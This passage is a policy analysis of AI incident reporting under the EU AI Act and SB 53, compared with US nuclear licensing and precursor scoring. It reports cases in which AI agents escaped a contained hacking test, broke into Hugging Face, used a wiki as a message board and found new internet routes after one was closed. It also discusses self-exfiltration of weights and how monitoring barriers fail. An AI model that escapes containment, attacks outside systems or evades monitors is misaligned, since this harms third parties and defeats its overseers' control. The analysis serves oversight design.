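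The Omnibus also redirects some reports. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model must now report serious incidents in that system to the AI Office, which passes the information to a national authority. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and AI in regulated products. Reports about a frontier developer's models and many of its own products would therefore go to the same office. *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados, advises affected companies to adapt their notification procedures.

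None of this affected Article 55, which has applied since August 2, 2025.

### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines in days for what the Act requires "without undue delay". Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta declined. A developer that has not signed must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that it does.

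Commitment 9 in the Code's safety and security chapter covers serious incidents. The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Event | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code of Practice, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach related to the model | Not a separate category | 5 days |
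| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

The five-day category expressly includes cyberattacks, the theft of model weights, and self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's control. A developer that follows the Code would have to report a serious theft within five days even if no one had been hurt, whereas SB 53 allows developers to wait until someone has been.

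The legal basis for that category is weaker than the deadline suggests. Neither hacking nor stolen weights appear in Article 3(49), and a voluntary code cannot add to the list. According to the preamble of the European Union's Omnibus regulation, such codes have "limited legal effect". If a signatory did not report a theft that had harmed nobody, the Commission could cite the broken commitment as a sign that the developer was not managing its incidents properly. Proving a breach of Article 55(1)(c) would be harder, because the Commission might have to argue that the theft itself was serious harm to property.

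The Code also sets stricter requirements than SB 53 after the first report. The developer must send an updated report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The developer must include an analysis of the root cause, covering any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on July 20, so a first report under the five-day rule would have been due by July 25. California's deadline would have been ten days later if SB 53 had applied. Under the Code, OpenAI would also have had to update its early account of why the agents attacked as it learned more, which SB 53 would not have required.

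On November 4, 2025, the Commission published a form for these reports. Its fields follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Commission also says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) traces this assurance to the Code itself and argues that it removes a reason for companies to claim that doubtful events fall below the threshold. The assurance probably helps a little, but it does not give the developer immunity or prevent the AI Office from using the reported facts to open an investigation.

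Signatories also have duties that begin below the reporting threshold. The AI Act itself never mentions near misses, but Hennis points out that signatories must reassess their whole safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. Near misses can also require an update to the Model Report, the document in which a developer tells the AI Office why it considers a particular model safe enough to release.

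### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI did notify the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). Neither the notification nor the date OpenAI sent it is public.

Euractiv also reported on September 18 that OpenAI had filed nothing about a second case, in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this and said that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with the company. Independent security researchers had revealed the case and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation.

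Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents took over a German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Hennis wrote on September 8 that the Commission had confirmed receiving a serious incident report about the wiki, but Euractiv wrote ten days later that OpenAI had not reported it. Euractiv's version seems more likely because it distinguishes the three incidents and Euractiv had followed the Commission's statements from the start. Hennis may have taken remarks about the Hugging Face report to refer to the wiki.

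If so, OpenAI reported the most serious of the three and left out the other two. Euractiv infers that the company may be reading the duty fairly narrowly. That reading is defensible on the wording of Article 3(49). Hennis observes that the wiki incident killed nobody, left critical infrastructure running, involved no known breach of fundamental-rights obligations, and would be hard to describe as serious harm to property. But all three incidents involved agents acting on outside systems in ways OpenAI had not intended, and two of them came weeks before the Hugging Face breach. A regulator that had heard about those two in May or June could have asked questions before July.

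No notification from Anthropic about its models' intrusions into outside organizations appears to be public.

### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is put on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption likely puts the breach outside the reporting rules.

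The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. MLex (2026) describes this question as central to the debate among lawmakers and legal experts. The Act describes real-world testing as something a company does on purpose to gather data on how a system performs outside the laboratory, a description that does not fit an accidental escape well.

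Two better arguments support applying the duty. Under the Act's preamble, a provider should report when either the development or the use of its model causes a serious incident, which would make little sense if development were wholly exempt. The preamble is not binding, but courts use it to interpret the articles. The second argument is specific to this breach. A few of the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, rather than of the unreleased research model. An exemption for testing before release can hardly cover a model already on sale.

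Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. This seems right. If OpenAI had tested only the research model, its lawyers would have had a much stronger case for not reporting the breach, although the danger to Hugging Face would have been the same. A license that covered a developer's training and testing, as well as its products, would avoid this problem.

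### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, a year after the rules themselves began to apply. It has these powers:

- **Request information.** The office can ask for documents and other information about a model. It does not need to have received an incident report first.
- **Evaluate the model.** If the information is insufficient to judge compliance, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
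- **Require mitigation.** The office can require the developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU.
- **Restrict or recall.** It can require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it.
- **Fine.** The Commission can impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so for breaking the rules, withholding information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a required measure.

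For a company with €10 billion in annual revenue, the largest fine would be €300 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

The office first used the mildest of these powers, the request for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) dates the first formal requests to August 24, three weeks after the office gained the power to enforce. On October 14, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, had disclosed that the office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. It is unclear whether these were the August requests. According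 to the Euronews account relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had first reviewed what the two companies disclosed voluntarily and found it insufficient.

The topics Virkkunen listed concern the companies' safeguards more than the harm their agents did. They are roughly what a regulator would ask about in a license review, and the AI Office could raise them without first deciding whether either company had suffered a "serious incident". The narrow definition is therefore less damaging in Europe than in California, because once an incident is public, the AI Office can investigate even if the developer was right that it had no duty to report. The definition still matters for incidents that nobody outside the company knows about.

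The Hugging Face breach took place in July, before the Commission's power to fine took effect, so the Commission would probably find it difficult to fine OpenAI for its conduct then. It might find it easier to fine the company for any failure to report that continued into August.

### How close is this to license review?

The possible results resemble those of a license review. The AI Office may take no action, impose conditions by requiring mitigation, restrict a model, or remove it from the market. Developers that follow the Code also give the office something like the grounds for a license, because each Model Report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable. The developer must update the report if events seriously undermine that explanation, and the Code lists serious incidents and near misses among the events that could do so.

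But the developer writes that explanation, and the AI Office does not have to approve it before release. When an incident casts doubt on it, the office has no earlier decision of its own to reconsider, so it has to build a case from the beginning and justify each measure. Under a licensing system, the law could require the developer to show that the original grounds for the license still hold.

A report under Article 55 also does not oblige the AI Office to act, even if the incident is grave. A national authority that receives a report under Article 73 has seven days to take appropriate measures, but the AI Office has no comparable deadline for a frontier model.

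The Omnibus contains a closer parallel, though it covers AI systems that a company builds on its own model, not the model itself. If the AI Office investigates such a system, the company can offer commitments, and the office can make them binding and close the case. The office may reopen the case if the facts have materially changed, the company has broken its commitments, or the office relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. None of these grounds requires harm. An incident could provide evidence for any of them, for example by revealing that a monitoring system the company had described to the office was switched off during tests. With "license" in place of "commitments", these grounds would be a reasonable starting point for a review trigger.

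The EU's powers are weakest over internal testing, where the summer's incidents began. Restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern a model's availability on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the hacking. The AI Office could have barred that model from the EU market, but this would not have affected test runs in the United States.

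## Which events must nuclear plants report, and how does a report reach the license?

US nuclear plants operate under licenses that the regulator can change because of what an incident reveals, while AI regulation in California and the EU has no such license. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's civilian reactors, requires reports even when no one has been injured. Most of its reporting criteria concern safeguards that failed, or would have failed if the plant had needed them.

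### What plants must report, and how fast

The most urgent reports go to the NRC's operations center, usually by telephone. The rule is section 50.72 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, or 10 CFR 50.72. The government's online edition, eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, sets three deadlines:

- **One hour.** The operator has declared an emergency, or has departed from the plant's technical specifications to deal with one. (Technical specifications are operating limits that form part of the license.)
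- **Four hours.** The technical specifications have forced a shutdown, the protection system has unexpectedly shut down a running reactor, or emergency cooling water has entered the reactor or should have. The same deadline applies if the operator plans a news release, or notifies another agency, about an event affecting health, safety or the environment.
- **Eight hours.** The plant or one of its main safety barriers is seriously degraded, or the plant is in a condition that nobody has analyzed and that significantly reduces safety. This group also includes unplanned activation of listed safety systems, a condition that could have stopped a safety function from working, a major loss of the ability to assess or communicate in an emergency, and the transport of a contaminated person to an outside medical facility.

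Only two of the non-emergency criteria mention harm to people. One covers a contaminated person, and the other covers news releases and gives a death on site as an example.

The criterion about safety functions is probably the most useful model for AI. The NRC names four functions: shutting the reactor down and keeping it safely shut down, removing leftover heat, controlling the release of radioactive material, and limiting the consequences of an accident. An operator must report a condition that could have prevented any of the four, even if the plant never needed that function while the fault existed. But the criterion doesn't cover a single broken pump if a second pump in the same system was ready to do the work.

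A separate rule, 10 CFR 50.73, requires a written licensee event report within 60 days of discovering an event. eCFR's *Licensee event report system* lists many of the same events and adds others, such as operating in a way the technical specifications prohibit. It also covers a single cause that disables equipment in several safety systems, or two independent parts of one system, because backups help little if one cause can disable them all.

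The written report must explain the cause of each failure, how the operator discovered it, which backup equipment was available, and what the operator will do to prevent a repeat. It must also mention similar earlier events at the same plant. A comparable rule would have required OpenAI to connect the Hugging Face breach to the message board and forbidden internet access its staff had seen in May, but SB 53 requires much less.

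10 CFR Part 21 extends reporting to suppliers. A company that makes safety equipment for a plant must determine, normally within 60 days, whether a suspected defect could create a substantial safety hazard, meaning a major reduction in the protection of the public. Once a director or responsible officer learns of such a defect, the company has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to send a written report. A similar rule for AI might cover a company that supplies the sandbox or monitoring software for several developers.

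Nuclear rules also exempt some effects of testing, but more precisely than SB 53 or the EU AI Act do. An operator need not report that a safety system activated during a test if the activation was part of the planned sequence. The same rule would have exempted the attacks on the practice targets in OpenAI's hacking evaluation, but not the escape onto the internet.

### From a telephone call to a colored finding

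Suppose technicians at a plant find during a routine check that a wrongly set switch would have stopped both emergency cooling pumps from starting. The reactor never needed the pumps, and nobody was hurt. The operator must still call the NRC within eight hours and send a written report within 60 days. The exception for a working backup does not apply, because the switch disabled both pumps in the system.

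NRC inspectors who work permanently at the site can start examining the problem the same day, and the agency may send a special team if the risk looks high enough. The inspectors record a finding if the operator failed, in more than a minor way, to meet a requirement or standard that it could reasonably have foreseen and met. Even a dangerous event may not lead to a finding against the operator if it was nobody's fault.

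The next step is the significance determination process, which estimates how much the failure increased the risk of damage to the reactor core. For many findings, the calculation is roughly:

*increase in core damage frequency = extra risk per year while the fault exists × fraction of a year it lasted*

If the disabled pumps raised the frequency of core damage by 2 in 10,000 per year, and the switch was set wrong for a tenth of a year, the average increase would be 0.0002 × 0.1, or 2 in 100,000, and the finding would be yellow. If the technicians had found the switch after four days, the increase would be about 2 in a million and the finding would be white.

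| Color of finding | Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | Usual response to one such finding |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | The operator corrects the problem and normal inspection continues |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Inspectors check that the operator has found and fixed the cause |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A broader inspection looks for wider weaknesses |
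| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | An inspection covers much of the plant, and the NRC considers an order |

The boundaries are ten times stricter when the calculation is for a large early release of radioactive material. The NRC uses other criteria for subjects such as security and emergency planning, where a core damage estimate makes little sense. The operator can dispute the color before the agency makes it final.

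The responses come from the action matrix, a table with five columns of increasing oversight. A plant's column depends on its combined findings and on performance indicators that it reports regularly. One indicator counts unplanned shutdowns. More than three in 7,000 hours of operation turn it white, even if every shutdown went as designed. Several minor events can therefore bring extra inspection even if none would alone. In the last column, the NRC considers performance unacceptable and does not permit the plant to operate.

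The system, called the Reactor Oversight Process, dates from 2000. It lets the NRC respond to most problems without taking action against the license.

### When is the license at stake?

A report does not by itself reopen a nuclear license. PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual* cites an NRC estimate of 563 telephone notifications a year from power plants and other licensees combined. The agency could not hold a formal license review after each one, and few would warrant it.

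Under 10 CFR 50.54(f), the NRC can demand written answers under oath from a power reactor's licensee to decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the license. This is probably the closest the NRC's rules come to a formal start for a license review.

A confirmatory action letter is a less formal tool. It records what an operator has agreed with the NRC to do, such as staying shut down until it has made certain repairs. The letter is not an order, but the NRC will probably issue one if the operator ignores it.

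The NRC can begin a proceeding to modify, suspend or revoke a license by issuing an order under 10 CFR 2.202. The order must allege violations or describe "potentially hazardous conditions or other facts" that justify the action, so the NRC does not have to prove that anyone broke a rule or came to harm. The licensee can demand a hearing, but the order can take effect immediately if the violation was willful or if public health, safety or interest requires it.

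In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. The agency acted because it had lost confidence in the people running the plant, even though there had been no accident.

The NRC can also issue an order after reaching an agreement with a licensee. In September 2026, it modified a license held by the US Air Force after a radioactive source became stuck in an irradiator at Kirtland Air Force Base. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026), the Air Force had promised in mediation to update its procedures and strengthen its safety culture, and the order made those promises legally binding, so breaking them would be a violation.

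The Atomic Energy Act also lets the NRC revoke a license because of conditions that would have justified refusing it in the first place, whether they come to light through a report, an inspection or some other means. This test would suit AI licensing well. An AI regulator could apply it with a lower threshold, opening a review when an incident gives it good reason to doubt that it would grant the license today.

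The NRC uses a partly separate process for punishment. It responds to most findings that receive a color with extra inspection rather than a civil penalty. It assigns severity levels, from I (the most serious) to IV, mainly to violations that were willful, caused actual harm or obstructed its oversight. Violations at levels I to III can lead to a civil penalty, which in 2025 could be up to about $372,000 per violation per day.

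Failing to report belongs to this second route because it obstructs oversight. The NRC can cite an operator for it even if the underlying event was harmless and the operator handled it well. A missed report under 50.72 or 50.73 normally ranks at Level IV, which carries no fine, but the level rises if the missing information would have led the NRC to reconsider a decision or investigate much further. This grading is reasonable because an honest mistake about a borderline event does much less damage than keeping the regulator from acting.

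### Davis-Besse: a grave incident with no release

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows how these tools work in a serious case, and that a regulator with enough power to act can still wait too long.

In August 2001, after other plants had found cracks in the nozzles that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors about their nozzles. It wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect them by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, asked to wait for a refueling shutdown planned for the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down sooner, but accepted a compromise date of February 16, 2002.

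In March, workers repairing the nozzles found a cavity about the size of a football in the lid. Boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining, less than three-eighths of an inch thick, held back water at over 2,000 pounds per square inch. If it had burst, the emergency cooling systems would have had to keep the core from melting, and FirstEnergy later found that debris could have clogged part of those systems. The lining held, no radiation escaped and nobody was hurt, so a rule that required reports only after an injury would have missed one of the most serious US nuclear events since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

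On March 13 the NRC issued a confirmatory action letter, under which FirstEnergy had to find the cause, assess the damage, repair it and obtain the agency's approval before restarting. A special NRC panel then drew up a restart checklist that covered the lid, other safety equipment, the company's system for correcting known problems, and whether managers had put production ahead of safety. The company installed a replacement lid from an unfinished plant in Michigan.

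The NRC approved the restart on March 8, 2004, just over two years after the plant closed, and issued an order modifying the license the same day. For five years, FirstEnergy had to pay for annual independent assessments of the plant's operations, engineering, safety culture and correction of problems. It also had to inspect the reactor vessel again partway through the next operating cycle.

The NRC never formally suspended the license, because FirstEnergy agreed to keep the plant shut down. This was quick and avoided a legal fight, but it probably worked only because both sides knew the NRC could issue an order. An AI regulator without that power could send a similar letter, but would have much less reason to expect a developer to comply.

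The NRC confirmed a red finding in May 2003, more than a year after the plant closed. In April 2005 it proposed a civil penalty of $5.45 million, the largest in its history, mostly for operating with the leak and partly for giving the agency incomplete or inaccurate information. FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed in 2006 to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution over false statements to the NRC. If the NRC had needed a final finding or penalty to keep the plant closed, it would have had to let the plant restart or find another legal power to use.

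### Should the NRC have acted sooner?

The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that a wish to limit the cost to FirstEnergy had strongly influenced the decision to postpone the inspection. The inspector general also found that the agency was in effect demanding proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant, when a lack of reasonable assurance that the plant was safe should have been enough. Richard Meserve, then the NRC's chairman, denied that the staff had put the company's finances above safety.

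The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, also criticized the NRC in 2004, saying it should have discovered or prevented the corrosion and that its risk estimate for the postponement was flawed. Rust particles had repeatedly clogged filters inside the reactor building from 1999, and photographs from 2000 showed rusty deposits running down the lid, yet the NRC had rated the plant a good performer under its oversight system.

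The staff deserve some leniency because they were relying on inaccurate information from FirstEnergy and did not know about the cavity. But they knew that similar plants had cracks and that nobody had properly inspected these nozzles. They also had a legal power that did not require proof of a violation. The inspector general's criticism of the standard of proof therefore seems right, whatever the staff's motives were.

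Like FirstEnergy, frontier developers will often know more than the regulator about a possible fault, and stopping to check will cost them money. If one developer's agents escape through a flaw in widely used software, a regulator could reasonably ask another developer with the same software to show that it is safe. A license could make an unsatisfactory answer a trigger for review, so the regulator would not have to wait for a second escape.

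### What the reforms have changed

The NRC is rewriting many of its rules. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, gave the agency 18 months to overhaul them. In March 2026, NRC officials said they would meet the November 23 deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026).

In September the NRC proposed to update the rules for reporting non-emergency events, clarify the reporting of defects, and reduce routine reporting and recordkeeping (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). Comments closed on November 9, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives March 31, 2027 as the planned date for the final rule. The reporting duties described above therefore still appear to apply in early December 2026. The first major reactor rule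 that the NRC completed under Executive Order 14300, in October, covered the review of new designs (gHale, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, 2026).

An earlier NRC paper gives some idea of which reporting requirements might be dropped. *Proposed Rule* (Furstenau, 2024) asked the commissioners to remove six of the immediate reporting criteria, including those for activation of emergency cooling and other safety systems, conditions that could have prevented a safety function, and both criteria that mention harm to people. Operators would still have had to telephone the NRC about seriously degraded barriers, unanalyzed conditions and unexpected reactor shutdowns.

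The case for dropping the six was that the events were not important to safety, did not need a prompt response, or would reach the NRC another way. Resident inspectors would often learn of them, and operators would still have to report some in writing within 60 days. But the change was expected to save only about $4 million to $5 million over the life of the rule. An NRC employee formally objected that it would reduce openness, shift work to the resident inspectors and take too little account of new reactor designs. Furstenau acknowledged that headquarters and the public would hear about some events later.

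Three of the six criteria have no direct counterpart in the 60-day rule: those covering news releases, a contaminated person, and the loss of emergency communications or assessment. The 2026 proposal may differ from the 2024 one, but if it also drops these three, the NRC will depend more on its inspectors to notice such events.

Inspection is shrinking at the same time. In February 2026, NRC staff recommended cutting the standard inspection program at a typical reactor by 38%, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) adds that the staff wanted a less subjective test for whether a problem is more than minor. A September 18 letter to the NRC's chairman on the Senate Appropriations Committee's website (2026) described the oversight process as already "rebaselined". Its signatories supported efficient regulation but questioned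 whether the NRC had studied the combined effect on safety of changing so many rules at once.

There is a fair argument for cutting reports that nobody uses. The NRC did so in 2000 to remove the burden of reporting events with little or no safety significance (NRC's *Reporting requirements for nuclear power reactors and independent spent fuel storage installations* (2000)). But such cuts are safest when inspection remains strong. An AI regulator would start without resident inspectors or decades of past reports, so it would have more reason to require too many reports at first and remove the useless ones later.

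### What carries over to AI, and what does not?

An AI license could copy the idea of a safety function by naming the functions that the developer must maintain, such as keeping a model inside its test environment, detecting forbidden actions, stopping a run and protecting the weights. The developer would have to report any condition that could have disabled one of these functions, unless an independent backup was working. The first route that OpenAI's agents found onto the internet in May, about six weeks before the Hugging Face breach, would have been reportable.

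Once a nuclear operator has notified the NRC of an event, it must also immediately report any "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". This duty applies only during an event that already qualifies for a report. An AI regulator could copy that limit to avoid requiring a report for every odd result in an evaluation.

The numerical boundaries are much harder to transfer to AI. The four nuclear safety functions follow from the physics of a reactor and are largely the same at every plant. Engineers also have decades of data on how often pumps, valves and generators fail, so they can estimate how much a broken part adds to the risk of core damage. AI has no agreed list of safety functions, no single accident comparable to core damage, and very little data on how often safeguards fail. A regulator could sort AI incidents into four colors, but a boundary such as "1 in 100,000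 per year" would at present be mostly guesswork.

Risk estimates also work best when failures are accidental, as when a valve breaks. After OpenAI closed its agents' route to the internet, the agents found a new one within a day of returning to work. Many copies of the same model may also find the same weakness. Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards, as an engineer might for two independent pumps, could therefore greatly understate the risk.

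A nuclear plant runs for decades with much the same equipment, so a color that takes a year to settle can still affect how the NRC supervises it. But a frontier developer may have replaced the model by then. An AI regulator would therefore need to decide from early, incomplete facts whether to open a review, as the NRC did when it sent its letter to Davis-Besse within days of learning about the cavity.

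## How can a near miss be scored when nobody was harmed?

An AI regulator acting on early, incomplete facts needs a way to tell an alarming near miss from a trivial one when neither caused harm. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission scores events at nuclear plants by estimating the probability that they would have led to reactor core damage, given what had already failed and which safeguards remained. It has done this since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor program.

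### Where the method came from

In October 1975 the NRC published WASH-1400, the first large attempt to calculate the likelihood of a serious reactor accident. Its method, now called probabilistic risk assessment, breaks an accident into steps and estimates the probability of each. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had understated the uncertainty in its results, but the group liked the method and wanted the NRC to apply it to real events. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) quotes the group's recommendation that "potentially significant sequences and precursors" be analyzed in the same way when they occur.

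The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 strengthened the group's case. Eighteen months earlier, a pressure relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where workers later found the corroded reactor lid. Operators noticed in time and closed a second valve behind it. When a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, nobody realized for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. The NRC set up the precursor program in 1979, and its list of past precursors gives the 1977 event a score of 1 in 1,000.

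### From an event to a probability

The analysts use an event tree. It starts with something going wrong, such as the loss of power from the grid, and branches at each safeguard, which either works or fails. Every path ends in a safe shutdown or in core damage. The analysts multiply the probabilities along each path to get its overall probability, then add the results for all the paths that end in core damage.

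To score a real event, analysts take a computer model of the nuclear plant and change it to match what happened. Equipment that failed gets a failure probability of 1, while equipment that worked keeps its ordinary failure rate, because it might have failed on another day. The resulting score, called the conditional core damage probability, is useful for near misses because good luck during the event doesn't lower it.

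Sometimes no emergency occurs while a fault is present, as with the wrongly set switch in the earlier example that disabled two cooling pumps. In these cases, the analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. The NRC also bases its colored findings on this increase.

An event with a score of at least 1 in 1,000,000 is normally a precursor. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page, a precursor is "important" at 1 in 10,000 and "significant" at 1 in 1,000, and the agency reports significant precursors to Congress.

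Some plants have a higher minimum threshold for events that begin with a disturbance such as a reactor shutdown. At those plants, such an event must score at least as high as a permanent loss of the plant's normal cooling would. In March 2024, for example, a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana caught fire and the reactor shut down automatically. Analysts scored the event at 6 in a million, below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million, so it did not count.

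Few events reach a full calculation. Nuclear plants filed 165 written event reports in 2024, and the first screening removed 141 of them, according to the NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Nine of the remaining 24 were precursors. Inspectors supplied a tenth precursor, a diesel generator failure that the plant had not covered in a written event report.

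From 2015 to 2024 the program identified 74 precursors, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the program began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A count of incidents would have weighted all 74 equally.

As of the end of 2024, the last event to reach the "significant" level was the corroded lid at Davis-Besse in 2002, which scored 6 in 1,000, or about 1 in 170. In that score, the analysts also included debris that could have clogged part of the emergency cooling system, and pumps that might not have coped with the debris.

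Precursor analysis has an advantage over the colored findings because it can combine faults, while the findings generally deal with one failing by the operator at a time. Suppose a diesel generator fails its monthly test and turns out not to have worked since the previous test. If the plant's other generator was out for maintenance during five of those days, the precursor analysts score those five days with both generators unavailable. For an AI developer, a comparable overlap might be a sandbox flaw that lasted a month and a monitoring system that was switched off for part of that month.

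The analysts can also score an event that was nobody's fault. After a diesel generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, the NRC decided that no failing by the operator had caused it, so there was no colored finding to use as a score. The precursor program still scored the failure at 10 in a million for one reactor and 5 in a million for the other.

A score does not determine what happens to a license. When the commissioners moved the program to the NRC's research office in 1998, they wrote that such work should "remain independent of licensing functions". The same separation seems wise for AI. If a high score automatically put a license at risk, every estimate behind it would be open to legal dispute, and the analysts would face pressure from both sides.

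### How a score decides the size of an inspection team

The precursor program can take months to assess a difficult event. The NRC needs a much faster estimate to decide whether to send inspectors, and how many. Management Directive 8.3 (NRC, 2023) sets out how staff should make that decision.

Staff first check the event against a list of descriptions that require no calculation. These include the loss of a safety function, an unexpected interaction between systems, repeated failures of safety equipment and doubts about how well the company is running the plant. If at least one fits, a risk analyst estimates the conditional core damage probability. Below 1 in a million, the event normally needs no additional inspection. As the estimate rises above that, the NRC chooses among three kinds of team:

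- **Special inspection.** Usually a few experts from the NRC's regional office.
- **Augmented inspection team.** Regional experts, with specialists from headquarters, other regions or outside contractors.
- **Incident investigation team.** A senior NRC manager leads it, and as far as possible its members have had no significant role in licensing or inspecting the plant. It normally has 45 days to deliver its final report.

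The score ranges for the three teams overlap, so that managers can take the uncertainty of an early estimate into account. The NRC's *Reactive Inspection Decision Basis for Power Reactors* (2023) requires regional managers to bring in headquarters once the estimate reaches 1 in 100,000. Staff generally have seven days to file the decision and the reasons for it. If the models are too weak to give a usable number, staff fall back on the written descriptions. (The NRC (2026) lists a May 2025 version of these instructions as the current one, so some details may have changed.)

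An incident investigation team has to consider whether the NRC's own actions before and during the event were adequate, but it does not decide whether the company broke a rule or whether the plant may restart. An AI regulator that had approved a developer's safeguards would need the same kind of review of its own actions, because its staff might prefer not to find that the approval was a mistake.

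The larger teams are rare. NRC staff recorded 112 of these evaluations between January 2018 and July 2022, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Processes for Deploying Reactive Inspection* (2023). Those evaluations led to ten special inspections and no larger team. The auditors found 28 more evaluations that staff had misfiled, which had led to another three special inspections.

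However, the auditors found that staff had not adequately explained their "no" answers to screening questions in 55 of the 112 evaluations, and that the NRC had withheld all but one of the 140 forms from the public. Those answers can end the process before anyone calculates a score. An AI regulator that copied the procedure should probably publish its reasons for not acting, with sensitive details removed.

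### An invented AI example

All the figures in this example are invented. A model that is taking a hacking test gets out of its sandbox and onto the internet. The developer stops the run, and nobody suffers any harm. The regulator wants to know how likely the escape was to end with the model copying its own weights to an outside server. Three barriers still stood in the way:

1. Monitoring should have stopped the run. It fails with probability 0.1.
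2. Access controls should have kept the model away from its weights. They fail with probability 0.05.
3. A limit on outgoing data should have blocked such a large transfer. It fails with probability 0.02.

Each figure has to be the probability that a barrier fails in this particular situation, given that the earlier barriers have already failed. The figures may come from smaller calculations. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes the fault tree, which works backward from a failure to its causes and connects them with AND and OR gates. For example, monitoring might fail because no alert goes off (probability 0.04) OR because staff see the alert and let the run continue (0.06). The probability that neither happens and monitoring works is 0.96 × 0.94, or about 0.9.

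The score for the escape is then:

*0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000*

Suppose the law requires a license review when the score reaches 1 in 1,000. This escape scores well below that, although the regulator might still send inspectors. Then an outside tester reports that the access controls fail about half the time, ten times as often as the developer thought. The score rises to 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 1 in 1,000, which triggers the review.

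The escape has not changed, and the model may never have gone near the access controls. The decision depended entirely on an estimate of how those controls would have performed. The developer knows the most about them but also has the strongest reason to prefer the lower figure.

One remedy would be to set the estimates in advance. The regulator could require a developer applying for a license to state how often it expects each main barrier to fail, and on what evidence. After an incident, the regulator would start from those figures rather than new ones the developer produced when it was facing a possible review. If one of the original figures proved ten times too low, that would be a good reason for a review whatever the final score, because the regulator had relied on that figure when it granted the license.

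### What is the AI equivalent of core damage?

The NRC can compare a fire in Louisiana with corrosion in Ohio because both scores refer to the same bad outcome. For AI, a stolen model, help with a biological weapon and an attack on a power grid would each need a separate event tree, and an incident could score high on one and close to zero on another. A regulator could name several outcomes in the license, score each incident against all of them, and use the highest score. That would be workable, but the choice of outcomes would be partly political, and the list might miss a new kind of accident.

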